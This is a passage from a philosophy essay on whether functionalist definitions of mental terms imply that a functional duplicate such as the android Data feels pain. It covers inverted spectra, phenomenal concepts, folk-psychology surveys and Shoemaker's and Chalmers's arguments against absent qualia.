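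Even then, someone could patch together artificial states to fit the clauses. In *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, Båve therefore requires the physical properties that serve as values to be sufficiently natural. This requirement does not exclude the device described earlier, with its damage sensor and loudspeaker. Only a longer theory can do that. Lewis noted that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. Folk psychology is long enough to exclude the device, but it does not exclude Data, and an analytic functionalist would not want it to.

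### Colours that change places

Even a long theory does not distinguish two states if it treats them alike. Suppose we knew only that nobody has the experiences of red and green at the same point in the visual field, and that both are equally unlike the experience of yellow. Call this condition G(X₁, X₂). Swapping X₁ and X₂ does not change it, so if a person's states r and g satisfy it in one order, they also satisfy it in the other.

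If "b experiences red" means that some X₁ and X₂ satisfy G and b is in X₁, then we get the unacceptable result that a person in r experiences both red and green, because r can be either X₁ or X₂. Lewis's version is also unacceptable, because the theory has two realizations in one person, so "the experience of red" names nothing.

Common sense can distinguish the experience of red from the experience of green by their causes, since ripe tomatoes cause the first and grass causes the second. This identifies each state within one person, but does not establish whether two people's experiences are alike. In Block and Fodor's inverted spectrum case, tomatoes give one person the experience that grass gives the other, yet both call tomatoes "red", stop at red lights and have all the other associated beliefs and reactions. The state that tomatoes cause in each person satisfies the definition of experiencing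 red, so the definition puts their experiences in the same class, although by hypothesis they differ.

One reply is that human colour experience is not symmetrical enough for such a swap to go unnoticed. The strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue, so someone with those two swapped would make odd judgements about which things look light. If common sense includes enough facts of this kind, the definitions can distinguish our colour experiences. But this depends on how human vision happens to work. If a creature with symmetrical colour experience is possible, the problem returns for that creature, and a definition that follows from the meaning of the word "red" ought to apply to it as well. A deflationist can instead deny that any difference remains once all the causal roles are the same, which is consistent but rejects the example without explaining it.

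Lewis's 1980 paper offers a compromise for an inverted person in an otherwise normal population. When he looks at grass, he is in the state that fills the role of seeing red for mankind in general, so in one good sense he sees red. That state also fills the role of seeing green for him, so in another good sense he sees green. The compromise works only because he shares his brain states with the rest of us. Data doesn't share them, so there is no common state to compare when we ask whether tomatoes look to Data the way they look to us, look the way grass looks to us, or produce no experience at all. The definition counts Data as seeing red in all three cases.

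### Thinking "I am in pain"

Bealer thinks the objection from inverted colours fails and offers another that does not depend on how experiences feel. It concerns people's beliefs about their own mental states. Someone who is in pain and attends to it usually believes that they are in pain. Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker both held that this kind of access to our experiences is part of what defines them, so the theory should include a clause about it. That clause contains "in pain" twice, once for the cause of the belief and once for what the person believes.

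Ramsification replaces both occurrences with the same variable. It also replaces "believes" with a variable for a relation, X₃. We should replace "attends" too, but we can leave it alone to keep things short. The clause then becomes:

If b is in X₁ and attends to its state, b bears X₃ to the proposition that b is in X₁.

Suppose Anna is in pain and attends to it. In Anna, X₁ is the brain state B₁, and some physical relation, N, plays the role of believing. According to the clause, Anna bears N to the proposition that she is in B₁. On a functional definition, to believe something is to bear to it whatever relation plays the role of believing, which in Anna is N. So Anna believes that she is in B₁, even if she has never heard of neurons. By the same reasoning, Data believes that he is in C₁. When Anna and Data each think "I am in pain", they have different thoughts, and neither thought is that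 its thinker is in pain.

Bealer's version uses self-conscious awareness where this one uses belief. He argues that people can be self-consciously aware only of having mental properties, and not, for example, of having blue eyes. If Anna is self-consciously aware that she is in B₁, then being in B₁ must be a mental property, which contradicts the view that mental properties are role properties. Båve, who restates the argument in terms of belief, considers it conclusive against the standard form of functionalism.

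Lewis has a possible reply to the argument, because he thinks that Anna's pain is B₁. Båve notes that someone who holds this view can accept the conclusion, as long as it means only that Anna has a belief about the state that is in fact B₁. In the same sense, people who believe that there is water in a glass have a belief about H2O, even if they know no chemistry. Bealer replies that "being in pain" must stand for the same property in all beings. If Lewis defines it as having whatever state fills the role, it stands for a role property, and the argument applies again.

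McCullagh denies that the two occurrences of "in pain" need the same variable. He suggests that Anna believes she has some physical property that plays the role of pain in her. Trying to state this role in full leads to a regress, because the clause about Anna's belief is itself part of the theory that describes the role, so the theory would have to contain a complete statement of itself. McCullagh solves this by letting Anna pick out the role with an incomplete description, one that omits every clause in which one mental word occurs inside another, as "pain" does in "believes that she is in pain". For our small theory, this leaves the original four clauses. Anna then thinks that she is in a state that is caused by damage and that causes both groaning and a further state that wrinkles the brow. A gerbil that never reflects on its own mind could have a state with this kind of role, and Data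 can have the same thought as Anna.

McCullagh considers the objection that this credits ordinary people with too much theory. He replies that, if functionalism is correct, the thought he ascribes to Anna is at least true in exactly the cases where "I am in pain" is true. The thought about B₁ is not, because it is false of beings who are in pain but have different realizers. But two thoughts can be true in all the same cases and still be different, and a child who has just touched a stove does not seem to be thinking about what makes people groan.

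*The Self-Consciousness Argument* (Bealer 2001) describes and rejects a different proposal, made by Michael Tooley. Tooley replaces the second "in pain" with a variable for concepts, so that Anna's belief contains the concept of being in pain rather than the state B₁. He also questions whether the clause about belief belongs in a definition of pain. Some animals may feel pain, and believe that they do, without being capable of conscious thought. And if everyone who thinks something and attends to their thinking also thinks that they are thinking it, one thought will lead to infinitely many.

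Bealer replies that he is attacking the functional definition of self-conscious awareness, and that no animal can have self-conscious awareness without the capacity for it. He avoids the regress with a weaker clause, under which an attentive person who is thinking something thinks that they are thinking something. A single extra thought satisfies this clause. His main reply is a dilemma about Tooley's variable. If it stands for concepts of physical realizers, Anna is again thinking about her brain. If it stands for mental concepts, Anna's thought has the right content, but the definition presupposes the concepts that functionalists hoped to build from physical and causal materials.

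Bealer also gives a version of the argument with no "that" clause. In this version, an attentive person in pain attributes the property of being in pain to themselves. Because "the property of being in pain" names a property, nobody can object that words work differently inside reports of belief. If we replace the name with X₁, Anna attributes B₁ to herself.

The dilemma affects whether we could work out that Data is in pain. If the definitions are of the kind functionalists wanted, an engineer who knew everything about Data's chips could deduce that he is in pain, because Data is in C₁ and C₁ has the right causes and effects. If the variables must instead stand for mental properties or concepts, a description of the chips does not supply their values, so the engineer cannot make the deduction.

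McCullagh's proposal seems to survive the dilemma, since its only variables are for physical properties and its description contains no mental words. It is more vulnerable to another point Bealer makes against Tooley. According to the traditional doctrine of acquaintance, people are directly aware of their own pain, without picking it out by any concept or description. If that is true, no description of a causal role captures what Anna is aware of.

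Båve tries to avoid Bealer's conclusion with a theory of concepts. He proposes that we identify the concept of pain by its role in thinking. For example, someone who has the concept is disposed to apply it to themselves when they are in pain. In Anna, some type of physical event plays this role, and B₁ causes her to have a belief of which that event is a part. Bealer's conclusion does not follow, because the theory no longer puts the word "pain" inside the description of her belief. But the theory then cannot include any statement of what the concept refers to. Båve thinks we can work out its reference afterwards by asking which state best fits the thinker's beliefs. On this account, Data has the concept of pain if something in him plays the same role in his thinking. Someone who thinks we get a phenomenal concept of pain by feeling pain will reply that Data could meet this condition and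 still lack that concept.

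## Whether words for experience can be defined this way

The Ramsified definition of "pain" picks pain out by its place in the whole common-sense pattern of causes and effects. Data's state C₁ has the right causes and effects, so by this definition he is in pain whenever he is in C₁. Deflationists believe that the definition captures what we mean by "pain" when we think about how a burn feels. Phenomenal realists believe that we also have another way of thinking about pain, which no description of causes and effects can replace.

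### The deflationist analysis

D. M. Armstrong gave an early version of the analysis in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He held that to think of something as a mental state is primarily to think of it as an inner state suited to producing behaviour of a particular kind, and in some cases also as one that particular stimuli are suited to produce. Lewis's version includes the effects of mental states on one another. In *Reduction of Mind*, a later summary of his views, Lewis calls himself an "ex-Rylean", meaning that he once followed the behaviourist Gilbert Ryle and still kept part of his legacy. He also says he does not know whether he is a functionalist, because people dispute what the word means.

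Since pain is a feeling, the analysis also makes Data conscious whenever he is in C₁. We get the definition by reflecting on the meaning of "pain", and we know from the description of Data that C₁ fits it, so there is nothing left to investigate. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis rejects the complaint that such a theory ignores what pain is like. He thinks this is impossible, just as it is impossible to consider whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors. On this view, someone who knows how Data's states are connected and still wonders whether he feels pain is like someone who knows that 91 is 7 times 13 and still wonders whether it is composite.

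In his 1972 paper, Lewis called the definition a hypothesis about the conventional meanings of words, which could be tested like any other. He had not tested it, but he offered one piece of evidence. Many philosophers had found behaviourism at least plausible, and the platitudes of common-sense psychology seem to people true by virtue of their meaning. We would expect both if mental words got their meanings from those platitudes. But this evidence is fairly weak. Children learn the word "pain" when they have fallen over and are crying, because adults have no other way to teach it. The link between pain and crying might therefore seem part of the word's meaning even if the word stood for what the child was feeling.

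Many people also think that nobody can mistakenly believe they are in pain. On a causal definition, pain and the belief that one is in pain are different states, so it seems that the belief could occur without the pain. Lewis did not say whether such mistakes are possible, but he showed how a functionalist could exclude them by making it an indispensable part of the theory that the belief never occurs without the pain. If the state that usually plays the role of this belief in Data then occurred without C₁, his states would no longer satisfy the theory. That state would not be the belief, C₁ would not be pain, and he would have no mental states at all. One faulty connection could deprive any of us of a mind in the same way, which is a serious drawback of making people infallible about their pains by this method.

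Deflationists face a harder objection about how people learn what an experience is like. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, illustrates it with Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. People who have never tasted Vegemite do not know what it tastes like, and lessons in physics or psychology will not teach them. His opponent concludes that tasting it provides a special kind of information that functionalists leave out.

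Lewis agrees that the lessons fail but denies that the missing thing is information. He thinks that knowing what Vegemite tastes like consists of abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it and predicting whether one would want more Vegemite ice cream. He compares us to a device that can store and reason about information. The device can also make a template of any pattern it encounters and use it to recognise the pattern later, but it may be unable to make a template from a description. When it encounters a pattern it already has a full description of, it gains an ability but no information. If Lewis is right, Data can know what pain is like, because having these abilities only requires states with the right effects.

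But people seem to gain new thoughts as well as new abilities. In *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, Balog imagines looking at a red flower and wondering whether other people's experience of it is also like this. That thought is either true or false, unlike an ability. She can also reason that if other people's experience is like this, they will find the colour warm. Lewis could say that "like this" stands for the state that fills a certain causal role, but then someone who knew all about the role could have had the thought before seeing red.

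### Concepts that depend on having the experience

The usual reason for believing in such thoughts is Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary, a scientist who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical and functional fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Many physicalists reply instead that she gains a new concept. Tye argues in *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts* that this concept cannot be a physical one, because Mary would then have had it in her room. She also knew the causal role of seeing red, so by the same reasoning the concept cannot be functional either.

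The argument also works for pain. Some people are born unable to feel it. They can learn that injuries cause pain, that pain makes people groan and that those who have it want it to stop. They could master the whole Ramsified definition and apply it correctly to everyone they met, yet they would still seem to lack a phenomenal concept of pain, a way of thinking about pain that one has only through having or recalling the experience.

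A concept can pick out a feeling without being phenomenal. Block's *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection* gives the example of "the property whose instantiation causes the noise 'ouch'". This description may well apply to pain, but a person who had never been in pain could understand it perfectly. The Ramsified definition is a much longer description of the same kind.

The philosopher Brian Loar developed the most influential account of phenomenal concepts in "Phenomenal States" (1990, revised 1997). He proposed that these concepts are recognitional. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird may later think "there's another of those" without being able to describe it. Similarly, someone with a familiar ache can think "that again". But we recognise the bird by how it looks, and another bird could look the same. We do not recognise pain by a further appearance that something else might share,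 so Loar held that the concept picks out the pain directly.

In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau doubts that recognition can determine what such concepts refer to. Two people might recognise the same birds even though one is thinking of a particular bird and the other of its species. And if a concept referred to whatever its owner would recognise as fitting it, nobody could misrecognise anything. Papineau's main examples are birds and people, but a patient expecting the dentist's drill can presumably also mistake a moment of cold or pressure for pain. He suggests instead that such a concept refers to whatever it has the function of gathering information about, usually the thing that first gave rise to it.

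For Block, a concept is a mental representation, and some representations contain experiences or mental images as well as word-like parts. A paint catalogue that prints a patch of colour in place of the colour's name works in a similar way. He gives the example of a cramp in his leg, which he can think of as "this sudden involuntary muscle contraction" or as "this [experience] thing in my leg". The brackets stand for an actual experience, and he picks out the cramp by attending to that experience. He can also think "this [experience] feeling", where the same type of experience helps him pick out the feeling of the cramp instead of the cramp itself.

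As Balog reads him, Loar sometimes writes as if a phenomenal concept tracks an experience, which suggests that the experience causes the concept to be used. But he also suggests that the experience is somehow present in the concept. Balog rejects the causal version because causal mechanisms can break down. If one did, a person might introspect a terrible pain while having no such experience, which strikes her as absurd. In her own account, as in Block's, the experience is part of the concept whenever someone uses the concept to introspect, and the concept refers to that kind of experience partly because it contains an instance of it. She contrasts this with our concept of an atom. Our brain state when we think of atoms is made of atoms, but that has nothing to do with why the thought is about them.

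If the experience must be present, however, it is hard to see how Mary could later think, truly, "I am not now having that experience". Papineau earlier compared phenomenal concepts to quotation, with a structure like "the experience: ___", in which a current or imagined experience fills the gap. He gave up this requirement because Mary can apparently have the thought without even imagining red. He now prefers the idea of a stored template, which a new experience can reactivate. Balog limits her account to introspection and sets aside cases such as telling a dentist "I am not in pain". That is reasonable, but she still has to explain how the patient is thinking about the same thing as someone whose tooth hurts.

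Whether Data can have phenomenal concepts depends on which of these accounts is right. If a phenomenal concept only tracks a state and lets its owner recognise it, Data could have one that tracks C₁ even if he felt nothing in that state, because tracking and recognising are causal processes. If a phenomenal concept must contain an experience, Data has none unless he is conscious. On either account, he would say with apparent conviction that he knows exactly what pain is like.

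### Two concepts and one property, or two

Since Mary and the person who cannot feel pain can have the Ramsified concept without the phenomenal one, the two concepts are different, but they may still pick out the same property. Block argues that "subjective" and "objective" apply to concepts rather than to the properties they pick out. If the experience of red is a corticothalamic oscillation, Mary already knew about it under that description in her room. When she sees red, she gains a new concept of the same experience and so learns an old fact in a new way. Physicalists can accept concepts from outside physics, as they already do with those of economics, without believing in anything non-physical.

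David Chalmers describes the resulting division among materialists in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*. Lewis and Daniel Dennett deny that there is a gap between knowing the physical truths and knowing the truths about experience. Loar and Tye accept this gap in our knowledge but deny that there is a corresponding gap in the world.

If Loar and Tye are right, the phenomenal concept of pain could refer to the role property that Data shares with us, a role that only a scientific psychology could describe, or the brain state B₁. If dualists are right instead, it refers to something non-physical. Balog points out that we cannot tell which by reflecting on the concept, because it refers to pain directly and not through a neurological or functional definition. A phenomenal realist can therefore still be a psychofunctionalist. A further problem is what our phenomenal concepts refer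 to in other beings, if they refer to anything definite.

Some philosophers argue that physicalists cannot consistently be phenomenal realists. J. J. C. Smart published a version of the argument in 1959 and credited it to Max Black. Suppose somebody discovers that pain is a certain oscillation in the brain. People could discover that the morning star is the evening star because they had picked out one planet by two properties, appearing in the morning and appearing in the evening. Our phenomenal concept of pain must likewise pick out the oscillation by some property, perhaps its hurting. If that property is also physical, then its being physical is a second discovery, which seems to require yet another property. Stephen White argued that a physicalist can avoid this difficulty only if the property is a causal role that is part of the concept's definition. This view is deflationism. White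 first used the argument to support deflationism and later to support dualism.

Block replies that no such series arises, because a phenomenal concept contains an experience of the kind it refers to and so needs no further property to pick the experience out. This assumes that experiences can be parts of concepts, and Block admits that someone convinced by the argument may take it as a reason to reject that assumption. Byrne, in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent*, describes belief in phenomenal concepts as fairly orthodox among physicalists since the 1990s, but some physicalists would rather do without them, and James Tartaglia has urged physicalists to give them up.

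The sentence "Data is in pain" therefore has several readings:

| What "pain" stands for | What the sentence requires | Whether the description of Data settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The role property | Data has some state with the causes and effects of pain | Yes. It is true when he is in C₁. |
| The human realizer | Data is in B₁ | Yes. It is never true, because he has no such state. |
| Whatever fills the role in beings of his kind, as Lewis proposed | Data is in C₁ | Yes. It is true when he is in C₁. |
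| The feeling, picked out by a phenomenal concept | Data is in a state that feels the way pain feels to us | No. It also depends on what that feeling is. |

If one person uses "pain" in the first sense and another uses it in the second, they can agree about everything that goes on in Data and still seem to disagree about whether he is in pain. They can avoid this by saying which property they mean. Rewording will not settle a disagreement about the last sense. A deflationist would delete the row for that sense because they think it repeats the first or the third in different words.

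### What ordinary people say

Lewis's platitudes are supposed to be common knowledge, so we can test some of his claims about them by asking people. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz used a company as an example of a group mind and asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how natural sentences about it sounded. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored well above the midpoint, but "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored well below it. People also found it natural to say that the company wanted or intended things. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people ascribe beliefs and intentions on the basis of functional organization, but that physical makeup also matters when they ascribe feelings.

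Those two sentences differ in more than the word "feeling", however, since only the first mentions what the company is upset about. Adam Arico found in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* (2010) that sentences about a group's feelings sounded more natural when they included such details. A company is also organized very differently from a person. People might deny that it has feelings because it lacks states with the right causal roles, and if so, the result would not count against a functional analysis.

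Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery studied judgments about individuals rather than groups in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010). Their participants read about either an ordinary student or Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera and grasping arms. In one story, Jimmy picks out a red box from among boxes of other colours. In another, he gets an electric shock from a box and then avoids it. On a seven-point scale, people without philosophical training tended to agree that Jimmy saw red but to deny that he felt pain. Philosophers were less willing to say that he saw red.

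Most philosophers regard seeing red and feeling pain as equally good examples of phenomenal states. If ordinary people shared this concept, they should have treated the two cases alike. Sytsma and Machery suggest that ordinary people instead care about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. In a further experiment, people were more willing to say that the robot smelled isoamyl acetate, a chemical most of them did not know, than that it smelled banana or vomit. But "see red" can also mean "detect red things", and participants may have understood it that way, in which case they were not ascribing an experience to the robot.

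Jimmy is much simpler than Data, but Bryce Huebner's study, *Commonsense Concepts of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2010), included a closer match to Data. Some participants read about a man whose brain cells had been replaced one by one with microchips that behaved exactly like them, and who acted like a human in every psychological test. Others read about an ordinary human, a robot with a human brain or a robot with a computer for a brain. People were about as willing to ascribe beliefs to the beings with chips as to those with brains, but less willing to ascribe pain to them. If this result holds generally, ordinary people do not think an exact match in causal role guarantees pain.

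Researchers have since asked similar questions about chatbots. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), and 67% thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences. Those who used it more tended to give higher ratings. For *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming had 410 people make decisions with advice from a chatbot. People who thought it more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who ascribed more experience to it took less. Ordinary people therefore seem to distinguish a system's intelligence from its capacity to feel, as phenomenal realists do.

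As evidence about folk psychology, these studies create a difficulty for deflationists. Suppose most people believe that only a living body can feel pain. If this belief counts as a platitude, the definition of "pain" must include a clause saying that X₁ occurs only in living bodies. C₁ does not satisfy this clause, so by definition Data would not be in pain. Lewis could exclude the clause by keeping only platitudes about causes and effects and about how mental states are classified, but he allows that there may be platitudes of other forms, so he would need a reason to leave out something people firmly believe about pain while keeping the rest. He could also reply that the belief is not a platitude, because he counts something as a platitude only if everyone knows it, and the participants disagreed.

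"Pain" also may not have a single ordinary meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain, the common-sense conception has two conflicting threads, one of which treats a pain as something located in a part of the body. Someone who denies that Jimmy feels pain may therefore mean only that nothing in his metal arm could hurt.

Even perfect agreement among participants would not show that a being was conscious. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), for example, Bongsu Kang, Jundong Kim, Tae-Rim Yun and colleagues asked 123 people to judge 99 passages from conversations with one chatbot, Claude 3 Opus. People were more inclined to think it conscious when a passage showed it reflecting on its own thinking or expressing its own emotions, and less inclined when a passage displayed a lot of knowledge. Their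 ratings varied with the text even though the same model had produced all of it, and none of them had examined how the model worked.

A deflationist could still use surveys to find out what "pain" means, then apply that definition to what engineers know about Data's states. A phenomenal realist would learn from the same surveys how people use the word. They could then pinch their own arm and ask whether Data ever feels anything like that, and surveying more people would not help them answer.

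## Arguments that an isomorph must be conscious

Someone who rejects the causal definition of "pain" may still have to accept that Data feels pain. Some philosophers argue that any being with our causal organization must feel something. They start from claims that most phenomenal realists accept, for instance that we know we have feelings and that our feelings affect what we do.

### How we know that we feel anything

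After discussing inverted colours, Block and Fodor (1972) raised a stranger possibility, that two states could have the same causal role although one feels like something and the other feels like nothing. Philosophers call this "absent qualia", where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience. In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Shoemaker (1975) allowed that colours could be inverted but argued that qualia could not be absent.

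His argument depends on pain's effect on our beliefs about ourselves. Pain makes people groan and suspect an injury, but it also makes them believe that they feel a certain way. Any state with the whole causal role of pain must also have this effect. Suppose a man is in such a state but feels nothing, so he has only ersatz pain. He groans and sincerely believes that he has a pain and that he dislikes how it feels. Neither his behaviour nor anything he could find by introspection suggests that he is not in pain.

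Shoemaker asks what entitles any of us to deny that we are like this man. A brain scan might show that he lacks a neural state that the rest of us are in whenever we think we are in pain. But this would be evidence that his pain isn't genuine only if we already knew that ours was, and our only evidence for that is introspection and behaviour, which he has too. So if this evidence is enough to show that our pain is genuine, it is also enough to show that his is.

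Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, sets out the argument in roughly this form:

1. If absent qualia are possible, the felt character of pain is entirely independent of pain's causal powers.
2. If a feature of a mental state is entirely independent of the state's causal powers, nobody can know about it.
3. We can know the felt character of pain.
4. Therefore, absent qualia are not possible.

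The second premise comes from a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about something only if it affects what happens. Shoemaker denies relying on verificationism, the view that a claim nobody could check is meaningless. He assumes only that when people talk about how they feel, they are talking about something they can know.

If the argument works, it applies to Data as well as to more exact copies of us. Folk psychology includes the link between pain and the belief that one is in pain, so Data's state C₁ must produce the counterpart of that belief. Data would therefore feel something when he is in C₁.

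The argument would not show what he feels, because Shoemaker thinks functionally identical people could have different colour experiences. He imagines dividing the spectrum into six segments, A to F. One day George reports that the two end segments look as if they had swapped places and turned upside down. His behaviour supports his report, since he can now easily distinguish shades on either side of the boundary between A and B that he used to confuse. Later, the same thing happens to B and E, and then to C and D. After the third change, George again judges the similarities between colours as everyone else does, but he says that each colour looks the way its opposite used to look. Shoemaker thinks we would have to accept that George's whole spectrum had inverted, because we would have good evidence for each change.

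This concession creates a difficulty because, if inversion is possible, a causal role cannot identify the belief that one is having this particular experience, so perhaps a functional isomorph need not have that belief. Shoemaker replies that his argument needs only the more general belief that one is in some felt state. He sees no reason why a functionalist who can define other beliefs could not define this one.

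If C₁ feels like nothing and Balog is right that an introspected pain is part of the thought about it, Data cannot share even this general belief. But he would be just as convinced as we are, and Shoemaker can still ask how we know we are not in Data's position.

### Mousetraps and ersatz pain

Block rejects the first premise. Some mousetraps work without springs, but springs still make a difference in the traps that have them. Similarly, the hurt of a burn may be what makes us cry out, even if something unfelt does the same job in another being. Block thinks Shoemaker is treating feelings like the colours of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. Nobody can find out what those colours are, because they don't affect what the computer does. If feelings are more like springs, we can know about them through their effects.

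Block describes a possible case of ersatz pain in a humanlike body with a little man in its head. The man has a blackboard, a bank of lights connected to the sense organs and a huge chart on the wall. If 1,975 is on the blackboard and the lights show input 342, he finds the corresponding box on the chart and follows its instructions to write 7,651 on the blackboard and press certain buttons. The chart describes you, so the body responds to everything as you would. When you have a headache and call for aspirin, the body calls for aspirin too, although the man inside may feel perfectly well. Block claims that someone who thinks the body has no headache need not conclude that your headache has no effects. He does not claim to have proved that the body has no headache.

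Block also finds the phrase "entirely independent of pain's causal powers" ambiguous. It could mean that pain itself could lose its feel and keep all its effects. The first premise is then false, because the possibility of ersatz pain shows only that some other state could have those effects. Or it could mean only that some unfelt state could have the same effects as pain. The first premise is then trivially true, but the second becomes the claim that we cannot know about a feature of our state if a state without that feature could have played the same role. Block thinks this claim begs the question.

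Block is right that real pain could have effects even if ersatz pain existed, and the mousetrap analogy explains how. But the analogy does not explain how anyone can tell that they have the feeling. We can check whether a mousetrap has a spring by looking inside, because a spring affects our eyes differently from an empty space. We check for pain by introspection, and ersatz pain produces the same introspective beliefs as real pain.

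Shoemaker defended his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981). He stressed that if an unfelt state could be functionally equivalent to pain, functionalism would fail as a general philosophy of mind. Block agrees that it would, because a being could then have the functional state without being in pain.

*A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (Macpherson 2010) reconstructs Shoemaker's reasoning about introspection without the disputed premise about causal powers. On this reconstruction, if ersatz states are possible, we do not know whether we have any phenomenal states. But we do know this, so ersatz states are impossible, and so are zombies, by which Macpherson means functional duplicates of us that feel nothing.

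An obvious reply is that people can know something even though they could have been wrong. Many philosophers think a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, or if it could not easily have been false. Our beliefs about our pains may meet these conditions whether or not Data feels pain. Macpherson finds this reply unsatisfying because it makes her knowledge depend on conditions she cannot check. She thinks she could know she was conscious even if everyone else on Earth were a zombie.

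She proposes instead that introspection differs in kind between us and zombies. When we introspect, our evidence is an experience, whereas a zombie has only the conviction that it has one. She supports this with Anton's syndrome, in which blind people claim that they can see. In her view, this is a real case of introspection going wrong, but such failures do not show that introspection is uninformative for the rest of us.

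Another response is to deny that we have the knowledge in question. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, defends illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. He argues that realists cannot give a coherent account of how an experience relates to the subject's knowledge of what it is like. Illusionism gives Shoemaker's question a simple answer, but an illusionist cannot then say that Data is conscious in the sense at issue.

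For a phenomenal realist, the strength of Shoemaker's argument depends on what introspection is. If introspection is only mental states causing beliefs, it is hard to see how we could know that our pain is not ersatz. If we are aware of pain more directly, as Macpherson and defenders of acquaintance believe, we can know this even if Data has the same beliefs and no feelings.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

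David Chalmers argues for a similar conclusion on different grounds in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He accepts that beings with our functional organization and no feelings may be logically possible, but argues that the laws of nature rule them out. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, according to which any being with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious being has exactly the same kind of experiences.

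We specify a functional organization, in Chalmers's sense, by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of the others. We also specify how the outputs depend on the components, but not what the components are made of. The description must be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers usually takes the components to be neurons. Two systems share a functional organization only if they are also in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise, a sleeping twin would count as sharing yours.

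Chalmers does not trust intuitions about which systems can feel. It seems as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could be conscious as that a well-organized crowd could be, yet brains are conscious. He therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that Robot, a silicon duplicate of himself, feels nothing, and looks for an unacceptable consequence.

Surgeons begin by replacing one of his neurons with a chip. The chip receives the neuron's electrical and chemical inputs, computes the neuron's response and sends the right signals to the neighbouring cells. Next they replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, with no chemical signals between them. They continue until no neurons remain and the patient is a copy of Robot. The pattern of causes stays the same throughout, so at every stage the patient behaves just as Chalmers would have.

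Suppose that at each stage the patient has a throbbing headache and is watching a basketball game between players in bright red and yellow uniforms. The original patient experiences all this and Robot experiences nothing. One possibility is that all or much of the patient's experience vanishes when the surgeons replace a particular neuron. They could then make the experience come and go by swapping a single cell for a chip and back, or perhaps by swapping a few molecules. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because all known fundamental laws relate one quantity to another continuously.

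The other possibility is that experience fades. Joe, a patient halfway between Chalmers and Robot, sees pale pink where Chalmers saw bright red and feels only a slight twinge in his head. He still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, and he believes what he says. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, but he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade at all, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

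In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Searle's patient understands his experience correctly but cannot report it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to his new belief that he is going blind, or to his horror at it. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and the chips are doing what the old neurons would have done. Unless thoughts can change without any change in how the brain functions, the patient cannot have noticed anything.

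This seems right, but an opponent can still say that Joe is badly mistaken about his experience, as people who deny their own blindness seem to be. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. But he counts Joe as unimpaired only because Joe's organization has not changed, and the opponent doubts that the right organization is enough for someone to judge their experience correctly. Someone who thinks that Robot talks about bright colours while seeing nothing already believes that chips can make what a patient says differ from what the patient feels. Our evidence that conscious, rational beings judge their experiences well comes entirely from beings with ordinary brains, so it is a weak guide to a brain that is half silicon.

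Chalmers more easily answers the objection that his argument uses the same trick as removing one grain at a time to "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap. That trick works by ignoring borderline cases. Chalmers allows that there could be a smooth range of cases between full experience and none, and objects to the middle cases because their subjects would be so badly mistaken.

Chips might be unable to do everything that neurons do. In that case the principle could still be true, but there could be no silicon duplicate for it to apply to. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is even compatible with consciousness being impossible without neurons or similar cells, if the laws of nature prevent other materials from having the right organization.

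### Switching between two circuits

Chalmers's fading-experience argument does not rule out an isomorph that sees inverted colours. If Robot saw blue where Chalmers saw red, the patients in between could see intermediate colours and describe them with the usual words without being wrong about how bright or varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore adds an argument in which a patient's experience changes suddenly.

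Suppose that Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. If we compare patients with ten per cent of their neurons replaced, twenty per cent, and so on, some neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps would not lead from red to blue. For simplicity, let the pair be Chalmers, who sees red, and Bill, who sees blue and differs from Chalmers only in having a silicon circuit in place of one small brain region. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that puts either the circuit or the original region in control.

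Flipping the switch makes Chalmers almost exactly like Bill, so the apple in front of him should look blue instead of red. If the switch is flipped repeatedly, the colour should switch back and forth. But both circuits affect the rest of his brain in the same way, so he carries on as before and notices nothing, even if he is paying full attention to the apple. Chalmers thinks this is harder to accept than Joe's mistake, because he would be missing a large change in his experience as it happened. The argument also works against absent qualia, since in that case his experience would switch between vivid and faint.

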